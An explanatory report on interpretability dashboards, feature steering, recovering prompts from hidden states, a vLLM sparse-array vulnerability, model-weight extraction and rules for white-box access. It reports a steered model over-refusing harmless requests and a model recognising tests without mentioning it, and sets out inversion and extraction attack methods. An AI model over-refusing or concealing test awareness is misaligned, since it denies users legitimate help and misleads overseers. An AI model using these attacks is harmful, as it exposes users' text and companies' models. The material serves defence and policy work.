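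Guide Labs tested its labels on people. Nine annotators looked at lists of words that were unusually common in texts with a given concept. In 55% of cases they recognised a clear concept, and in 17% they found the list incoherent. Eight annotators then rated how well different labels fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the labels came from:

| Source of the label | Average fit, out of 5 |
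|---|---|
| Guide Labs' language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

So the machine-written labels describe the texts at least as well as people's labels do. But the annotators saw only words from the texts, and a concept could behave differently inside the model. To test that, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well labels matched the tokens that their concepts promote. The average rating was 3.81 out of 5 for the chat version of Steerling-8B, the version Clarity uses.

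By Guide Labs' measure, concepts account for about 89% of the chat model's output, but this figure includes the unknown, or unlabelled, concepts. In the "lion" example, the measure gives (1.5 + 3) / 5 = 90%, although labelled concepts supply only 30% of the score. Known and unknown concepts also overlap more after chat training. The overlap measure, where lower is better, rose from 1.5 to 2.9, so the unlabelled concepts may contain part of a labelled subject. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

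### Trust without better decisions

Ten participants in the dashboard study linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had inferred their traits correctly. That is a poor reason to trust its advice, because a chatbot can correctly infer that a user is a 25-year-old woman with a degree and still recommend a hotel that has closed. Chen and colleagues asked participants whether the controls had improved the chatbot's suggestions, but they didn't measure the quality of the advice or of participants' decisions. Their study therefore shows that a display can change people's trust, but not whether it helps them tell good answers from bad ones.

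Plant and Guo draw too much confidence from a display in their own demonstration of Clarity. They ask for a description of a computer scientist and get one that assumes the scientist is a man. After they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the new description is gender-neutral, and they conclude that they can be "more confident" in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But one rewritten description is weak evidence of how the chatbot would perform in hiring. Suppressing nouns for people may only have removed the words that revealed the assumption, and the chatbot could still rate a woman's application below an identical one from a man. To find out, they would need to give it applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

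Users can also easily mistake Clarity's list of training passages for a list of sources. The software averages the model's internal state over a piece of the reply, converts the result into the format of a separate text-embedding model, and searches about 11 billion stored passages for the closest matches. Madsen and colleagues state that these passages are similar to the reply and may not have caused it. A passage on the right topic could contradict the reply.

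### Wrong and unwelcome guesses

Averaged over all turns, TalkTuner's guesses were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The study was too small to establish a general difference, but some errors look like stereotypes. The dashboard classified two women as men with little schooling, one after she asked for camping ideas and the other after she mentioned that she didn't own dresses. It classified a third woman as a man after she mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. One female participant felt "a little offended" at not being understood.

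The dashboard can accurately show what the model has inferred about a user even when that inference is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch several times. The display is useful in such cases because it explains the odd answers. Hiding the guess or correcting only the number on the screen would not fix the bad advice.

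Accurate guesses can also be unwelcome. Five participants were uncomfortable that the chatbot inferred their demographics at all. Seven had privacy concerns, such as companies using the information for targeted advertising. Correcting a mistake can be unpleasant too. One participant pointed out that someone with little money might not like having to set their socioeconomic status to "low".

### Controls with side effects

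A control's label suggests that it changes one thing. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether this holds for 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political views. The researchers steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, medical knowledge, social bias, and views on abortion and immigration.

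Between −5 and 5, steering had relatively little effect on the knowledge scores for any of the 29 features. Beyond that range the scores fell sharply, and at some extreme settings the model became unusable. But staying within the range didn't prevent effects on other subjects. The table shows what happened as the strength rose from −5 to 5:

| Feature | Effect on its own subject | Effect on another subject |
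|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias rose by 10% | Age bias rose by 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |

A feature specifically about immigration changed the model's answers on immigration by only 3.9%, far less than the anti-abortion feature did. A user who turned up "gender bias awareness" to make the model fairer would have made it less fair. The researchers explain that their labels describe the texts in which a feature fires, and these texts don't show which way the feature will push the model's answers.

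Some controls did work as a user might hope. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. In preliminary experiments, though, prompting was about as effective and as precise as steering. The study covered only 29 of millions of features, and the researchers sampled ten answers per question, so they could have missed small effects.

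Later results on bias are more favourable to steering. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias and tuned it on the bias test Anthropic had used. This improved results on that test by 12.8%, more than prompting did. The gain was 8.3% on a second test and only 1% on a third, so a control that works well on one measure of bias may do little on another.

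Other kinds of control can also have side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes steering Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to refuse harmful requests. The model then also refused more harmless requests, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. It didn't refuse any questions in the recall and reasoning tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

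A safe range of steering strengths for one model doesn't carry over to another. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which imitates Golden Gate Claude with an open model, reports that the best strength was about half the usual size of a layer's activations. The usable range around that strength was so narrow that it was hard to find one value that worked for every prompt.

#### Steering with built-in concepts

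Building concepts into a model doesn't remove the cost of steering. Madsen and colleagues tested Steerling-8B on 72 concepts and had a language model score the text from 0 to 2, for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training that included practice at it | 1.25 | 1.06 |

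Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. Without the further training, about a third of the less common concepts didn't respond to steering at any strength. The further training improved the scores for both concept expression and text quality, but quality was still well below that of prompting. Guide Labs left the steering exercises out of the final chat training.

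Suppressing a concept can also promote unrelated words. Each concept raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it raises the ones it normally lowers. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Suppose the concept adds 2 to the score of "journal", nothing to "study" and −1 to "problem":

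| Token | Original score | Concept subtracted | Only positive effects subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| study | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| problem | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Plain subtraction makes "problem" the top choice. Guide Labs therefore subtracts only the positive effects at the output step, which makes "study" the top choice.

### What users gained

The dashboard revealed biases that users of an ordinary chatbot would not have seen. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing their traits on the dashboard and comparing the results. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he lowered his socioeconomic status, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way, and said it made her sad that the best settings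 didn't match her profile. Discoveries like these often lowered people's trust in the chatbot, which was reasonable.

A chatbot's answers can vary between attempts, so some of these differences may have been due to chance. But Chen and colleagues found a similar case in their own tests, where the model always chose its most likely next token. They asked about travel to Hawaii, and the model offered both direct and connecting flights. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

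The controls also gave participants a quick way to correct the chatbot's wrong assumptions about them. Five people, without being asked, compared the controls with prompting and preferred a button to typing out their details again. Some who disliked being profiled still wanted to keep the display. One said that if the chatbot was going to have a model of her anyway, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

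### Design choices

Users need a way to check labels, such as Neuronpedia's option to test a feature on their own text. A panel like Clarity's should also show how much of an answer the labelled concepts leave out, so that they don't look like the whole explanation. For "lion", it would show 30% from labelled concepts, 60% from unlabelled ones and 10% from the remainder.

To avoid unearned trust, a product can show the original and steered answers together, as Neuronpedia and Clarity do, and generate several of each so that users don't mistake random variation for an effect of steering. It should describe matching training passages as "similar text" rather than as sources. The developer also needs to test whether the display improves users' decisions, for example by giving two groups the same questions and chatbot answers, some of them wrong, and showing the display to only one group. If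 that group accepts more of the wrong answers, the display is harmful even if people enjoy it.

Guesses about personal traits should stay hidden until the user asks to see them, and should read "unknown" until the evidence is strong. Before launch, the developer should measure accuracy separately for different groups, since an average can hide a problem like the one in TalkTuner. Users also need a way to clear a guess without choosing another category. Clearing it should change the model's answers as well as the display, which the developer can check by comparing answers before and after. The privacy concerns are a good reason not to store the guesses or use them for advertising.

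A small set of well-tested controls is safer than a search box for thousands of features. The developer should limit each slider to a range tested on that model and check how it affects subjects that its label doesn't mention. Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* describes removing features associated with harmful or explicit material from Ember and considering safety researchers' requests to study them. If a prompt achieves the same result as a slider with less damage to the text, the product should offer the prompt instead.

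## Protecting data, servers and models when access is opened

Activations reveal much more about a user than the age and income that TalkTuner guesses. Someone who obtains the hidden states from a conversation can often recover the conversation almost word for word. Opening a model's internals also creates risks for whoever runs it. A malformed request can crash the server, a competitor can copy part of the model, and someone with write access can weaken the model's safety training.

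### Recovering text from hidden states

Some systems run a model's first layers on the user's own device and send only the hidden states to a server. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) points out that this protects privacy only if nobody can turn the hidden states back into text. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* makes a similar case for sending a server embeddings instead of text. But an unmodified embedding is a row copied from the model's embedding table, so anyone who has the table, including the company running the model, can look up which token it represents.

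Later hidden states mix information from many tokens, so it is less obvious that they identify the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in GPT-style models two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last hidden states, where θ stands for all the model's weights. If D(θ) = 0, the prompts look identical from that state.
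2. D is a real-analytic function, which is an especially smooth kind. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. D isn't zero everywhere, because some weights do separate the prompts. For example, an attention head could look at the first token where they differ.
4. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. A training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but can't flatten a region with volume into one without, so training doesn't create collisions either.

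There are exceptions, such as a model in which someone has deliberately given two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't establish how far apart two hidden states are, and an attacker couldn't use a difference smaller than the rounding error. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared about five billion pairs of prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, well above their collision threshold of one millionth.

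#### How inversion works

Nikolaou and colleagues recover the text, a process called inversion, one token at a time. Their method, SIPIT, relies on the fact that a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the attacker has obtained the hidden states (2, 1) and (0, 3) for a two-token prompt. The attacker runs each token through the same model:

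| Text tried | Hidden state at its last token | Match |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | No |
| b | (2, 1) | Yes, with the first state |
| c | (0, 2) | No |
| ba | (1, 0) | No |
| bb | (4, 2) | No |
| bc | (0, 3) | Yes, with the second state |

Recovering a 20-token prompt from GPT-2's internal representations takes SIPIT at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million, even though the number of possible prompts has 95 digits. Using gradients to decide which tokens to try first reduced the average time from 65 minutes to 28 seconds.

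The attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. In theory, the last hidden state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't have an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) reports that a decoder given only one hidden state from GPT-2 got 7.8% of tokens right and never recovered a whole prompt, while a decoder given the hidden state at every position recovered 94% of 32-token prompts exactly.

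Keeping only the last token's hidden state gives some protection, but an attacker who suspects that a user typed a particular sentence can still confirm the guess by running that sentence through the model and comparing the result with the stored hidden state.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recover much longer prompts from hidden states. An attacker who has the weights can adjust a set of input embeddings until they produce the observed hidden states, then pick the token nearest to each embedding. An attacker who doesn't have the weights but can run texts through the model and see the hidden states can train a second model to translate hidden states into text.

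All the results below assume that the attacker sees every position. F1 measures how many tokens the recovered text shares with the original, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Study | Model | What else the attacker has | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Weights | 20 tokens | 100% of tokens |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | Weights | 10 tokens | 100% of tokens |
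| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 small | Weights | 10 tokens | 66.9% to 97.5% exact |
| Bell | GPT-2 small | Examples of text with hidden states | 32 tokens | 94% exact |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Weights | One of 4,112 tokens | F1 of 86.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Examples of text with hidden states | 26 tokens on average | 61% exact, F1 of 96.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Examples of text with hidden states | Long questions about mental health | 2% exact, F1 of 90.8 |

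The range for Słowikowski and Majewski comes from letting their method check more candidate tokens. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a shared set and was at least 27 times faster.

An attacker without the model's weights does worse when the victim's text is unlike the attacker's training examples. Dong and colleagues trained their translator for the 70B model on general requests, and its F1 score was 90.8 on mental health questions and 60.4 on programming problems.

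An inexact recovery can still expose the most sensitive part of a text. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the method almost always recovered names, numbers and technical terms. Most errors were on common tokens such as "the", "and" and commas, whose embeddings lie close to many others. An attacker can also check the recovered text without the original by running it through the model. If the text is correct, the resulting hidden states match the stolen ones almost perfectly, and an error makes the mismatch about ten billion times larger.

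#### Why noise and lower precision don't solve the problem

Dong and colleagues tried several defences on Llama 3 8B. They measured the damage to the model by its MMLU score, which would be 25% from guessing alone:

| Defence | MMLU score | Text recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | Slightly lower | Almost unaffected |
| At least 70% of each hidden state set to zero | Close to guessing | Similarity in meaning still above 70 out of 100 |
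| Moderate noise on the input embeddings | Below 40% | Almost unaffected |
| Strong noise on the input embeddings | Close to guessing | Fails |

A similarity of 70 can still mean that much of the wording is wrong. In another test, a similarity of 72 went with an F1 score of only 43, and an older attack that got no tokens right still scored 44 for similarity. Setting most of the hidden state to zero therefore hides much of the wording, but it also makes the model useless.

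Bell searched for a better compromise by testing 1,536 combinations of model, layer, noise type and noise strength. A combination passed if the model's top prediction stayed the same at least half the time and an attacker could pick the right text from 50,000 candidates no more than half the time. None passed, even when Bell required the prediction to stay the same only 20% of the time.

The most protective noise was strongest in the coordinates that matter least to the model's predictions. It reduced exact recovery of GPT-2 prompts from 94% to zero, while equally strong noise in every coordinate left 22.6% recoverable. Bell also trained small models with a separate, narrow stream for making predictions. These did reach the target region, but their perplexity was about five to six times that of an ordinary model of the same size.

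These results matter most for systems that send hidden states on to the rest of the model. A developer who stores activations to train a probe doesn't need them to produce good predictions, so noise that ruins the model's predictions might still leave the probe accurate. Neither study tested this. They also didn't test coarse rounding of the stored activations, since the 4-bit results concern the model's weights. Before relying on either defence, a developer should test the altered activations against an inversion attack trained on data with the same noise or rounding.

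#### How to store activations

The safest rule is to treat activations as if they were the text they were computed from. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection duties should apply to activations as they do to text. They note that the Hamburg data protection commissioner's 2024 opinion, which held that a language model's weights are not personal data, doesn't cover the hidden states computed from a user's prompt.

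Stored activations need the same access permissions, encryption and deletion date as the conversations they come from. The developer also has to record which request produced each activation. Otherwise, deleting a conversation could leave a recoverable copy of it in a research dataset, a backup or a saved KV cache.

Storing only a probe's scores saves disk space and also protects users. The scores can still be sensitive, for example if the probe detects signs of illness, but they can't be turned back into the full text.

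A company that sends an outside auditor activations from private conversations shouldn't assume that they hide what users wrote. The same applies to Petals, where a contributor's computer receives the hidden states of other people's prompts. Dong and colleagues recommend running the whole model on hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. This protects the data from the server's operator, but not from someone with permission to read the activations.

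### Attacks on the server

A service that lets users supply activations or embeddings has to process arrays built by strangers, which can expose it to attack. For example, vLLM has an optional feature that accepts prompt embeddings. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that the model can process vectors that don't correspond to any token in its vocabulary, which makes the feature useful for research. *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a vLLM flaw that came to light in November 2025, in which a malicious array could crash the server and potentially let the attacker run code on it.

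The problem involved sparse arrays, which save space by listing only the non-zero values and their positions. Suppose an array has length 8 and its only non-zero value is a 5 at position 2. To turn this into an ordinary array, PyTorch reserves eight slots in memory and writes the 5 into the right one. If a malicious file gives the position as 2,000 and nothing checks it, PyTorch writes the 5 into memory that another part of the program may be using.

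PyTorch can check the positions, but since version 2.8.0 it hasn't done so by default. vLLM loaded the files in a restricted mode meant to stop them from running code, but the faulty lines reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2025-62164* show that this mode didn't turn on the position check.

#### Three attempts at a fix

vLLM's developers released a patch in version 0.11.1, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), it only turned the feature off by default. Servers that turned it back on could still receive malformed arrays through another route until version 0.13.0.

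In August 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) reported a way around a later version of the check. The check was a setting shared by the whole program, so one request could finish and switch it off while another was still loading its array. Version 0.26.0 fixed this. GitLab's advisory database lists a separate 2026 bug in which a request containing only prompt embeddings shuts down the entire server if the model encodes positions in a certain way.

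Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the original flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists no acceptable workaround. Its explanation says an attacker doesn't need to log in, although the score assumes a low level of access. The August 2026 flaw received a lower score of 6.3.

vLLM's API key protects only some of the server's endpoints, and vLLM's developers tell operators not to rely on it alone. They also say to enable prompt embeddings only for trusted users. An operator who needs this feature should keep vLLM up to date, accept only ordinary arrays of the expected shape and number format, and run the server where it can't reach other customers' data. Services that accept steering vectors need the same precautions.

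#### Running other people's experiments

Researchers often need to send a whole experiment, not just an array. Anthropic's Garçon let them run any code, but only on a private copy of the model, because sharing one copy between users would have been unsafe, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain. This suits trusted colleagues, but it needs many GPUs, and a private copy doesn't by itself stop the code from reading the weights or other files on the machine.

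NDIF's published design lets strangers share one copy of a model. Users sent the server an intervention graph, the plan of operations that early versions of nnsight built, and the server rejected any operation that wasn't on its approved list. A graph made only of approved array operations can't open a file or connect to another computer. Users couldn't access the weights directly, but they could imitate a change to the weights by changing the activations those weights produced. The server also tracked each person's use.

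A list of approved operations still doesn't guarantee safety, because the server also has to check the data. Converting a sparse array into an ordinary one is normally harmless and could easily be on such a list, but vLLM failed at that step.

nnsight no longer builds these graphs. For a remote experiment, it now packs the user's functions as source code, compresses them and sends them to NDIF, which runs them alongside the model. This gives researchers ordinary Python, but Python can also open files, use the network and fill up memory. The safety argument that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues made for graphs doesn't automatically cover it, so the protection now depends on how well the server confines the code.

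| Design | What the user sends | Model copy | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed options, as in vLLM-Lens | Layer numbers and steering vectors | Shared | Malformed arrays |
| NDIF as published | A graph of approved operations | Shared | A bug in an approved operation |
| NDIF with current nnsight | Python source code | Shared | Code that escapes its restrictions |
| Garçon | Any code | Private | Access to the weights and the machine |

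NDIF's server software is open source, so a company or university can run its own. Before inviting outside users, it should submit test experiments that try to open a file, contact another computer, change a model weight and use too much memory, and confirm that the server blocks all four. Running each user's code in a separate process with no network connection limits the damage if one of these restrictions fails.

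### Copying the model

An attacker can learn about a model's weights without breaking into the server. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the ordinary paid service for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state and estimated that recovering its whole output matrix would cost under $2,000.

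The attack works because a model has far more output scores than numbers in its hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is a single number *h* and the output matrix for three tokens is W = (1, 2, −1). If *h* is 2, the scores are (2, 4, −2), and if *h* is 3, they are (3, 6, −3). Every list of scores lies on the same line, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has only one number and that W is some multiple of (1, 2, −1).

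The same reasoning works for larger models. If the columns of *H* are the final hidden states for many prompts, the table of all their scores is

S = WH

The number of independent directions in *S* can't exceed the width of the hidden state. GPT-2 gives 50,257 scores per token, but they vary in only 768 independent directions. The attacker can't recover *W* completely, because for any invertible matrix *M*,

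WH = (WM⁻¹)(MH)

so WM⁻¹ explains the scores just as well as *W* does.

Commercial services usually show the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues worked out the other tokens' scores using an option that lets customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. After they reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make it harder. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the score-adjusting option with the returned probabilities in the way the attack required.

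Access to activations would remove the remaining uncertainty about *W*. In the small example, an attacker who sees that *h* is 2 when the scores are (2, 4, −2) can divide the scores by *h* to get W = (1, 2, −1) exactly. For GPT-2, 768 independent hidden states from just before the output step, together with their scores, would determine all 38.6 million numbers in the matrix. The output matrix is a much smaller share of the weights in a large model, but someone who can see every layer's inputs and outputs can also train a copy of each layer separately, which is much easier than learning the whole model from its replies.

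Dong and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from activations alone whether an unknown model was derived from Llama 2, Llama 3 or Qwen2.5. They then used about 9,500 general prompts to train Llama 3 to reproduce the hidden states of a medical model derived from it. Using this imitation to recover input text from the medical model's activations raised the F1 score from 32 to 43. They didn't test whether the imitation could replace the medical model, and they started from the public model it was derived from, which someone copying a secret model might not have.

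A company can reduce the risk by giving users measurements, such as one probe score per prompt, instead of hidden states. It has to limit each user's total number of measurements, because someone who can choose what to measure could request the hidden state one coordinate at a time. The company can also avoid giving the same user both hidden states and full output scores.

### Misuse of write access

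Changing a model's activations can weaken its safety training, even when the user is trying to change something else. Anyone who downloads an open model can already make these changes, so restrictions on a hosted service mainly protect closed models.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that tools like theirs could help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities, and call for monitoring. A service that allows steering should therefore check the steered model's replies, because safety tests on the original model don't show how the altered one behaves. The service should also identify its users and log the changes they make.

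### Who should get which access

Casper and colleagues argue that audits need white-box access because an auditor who sees only a model's replies can easily miss a fault that the test prompts don't trigger. With gradients, the auditor can search much more efficiently for prompts that trigger such faults. Activations can help explain a failure, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues accept that this access could leak a company's secrets, but think technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk low.

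In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examine what kinds of access different research methods need and propose research interfaces that offer more than the ordinary commercial service without giving away the weights. The Bau Lab, a research group involved in NDIF, credits them with the idea of structured access, in which researchers work on a model that someone else hosts. NDIF provides this kind of access to open models and, according to its website, charges researchers nothing.

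The evidence that white-box access finds more faults is mixed. In AuditBench, the best text-only tools beat every white-box tool on average. A stronger argument for opening access is that outsiders need activations to check what companies report about them. Anthropic, for example, relied mainly on activations when it reported that Claude Mythos Preview often recognised tests without mentioning it. An evaluator who sees only the model's replies can't tell whether that finding is right, or whether another company has missed the same problem.

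The four risks are manageable for a small number of known evaluators. They can use their own test prompts, so they don't need users' conversations. They can work on a separate copy of the model on the company's hardware, where a crash affects nobody else, and the company can check any results before they leave its servers. A contract can cover the remaining risks. The evaluators' test questions also need protection, because the company could recover them from its logs or the activations and train the next model on them. The contract should also forbid the company from keeping or using the tests.

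It is much harder to justify the same access for the public. A company can't vet millions of users, and most of them have no need for raw activations. A reasonable division would be:

| Group | Reading | Changing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything their work requires | Everything, including weights | Users' activations only with permission to read the conversations |
| Outside evaluators | Activations and gradients at every layer | Activations, and fine-tuning for the most serious risks | A separate copy on the company's hardware, with checks on what leaves |
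| Researchers | Everything on open models, approved measurements on closed ones | Activations on open models, by application on closed ones | Named accounts, restricted code and a limit on total output |
| The public | Tested labels for their own conversations | A few tested controls | No raw hidden states, and safety checks on the altered replies |

This gives evaluators more access than they usually get now. It is close to Charnock and colleagues' highest access level, which they would reserve for cases that need it.

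#### What the law requires

Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies with the most capable models should normally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Because the code specifies only "appropriate" access, a company and an evaluator can disagree about whether that includes activations.

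The EU's AI Act is binding and gives regulators more power. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. But this power doesn't give academic researchers or private auditors a right to look inside a model.

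The United States has no comparable federal law. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the news site *Transformer* compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Even evaluators working inside a company may see only prompts and replies, so a law meant to allow inspection of a model's internals would need to name activations, gradients and the right to change them.
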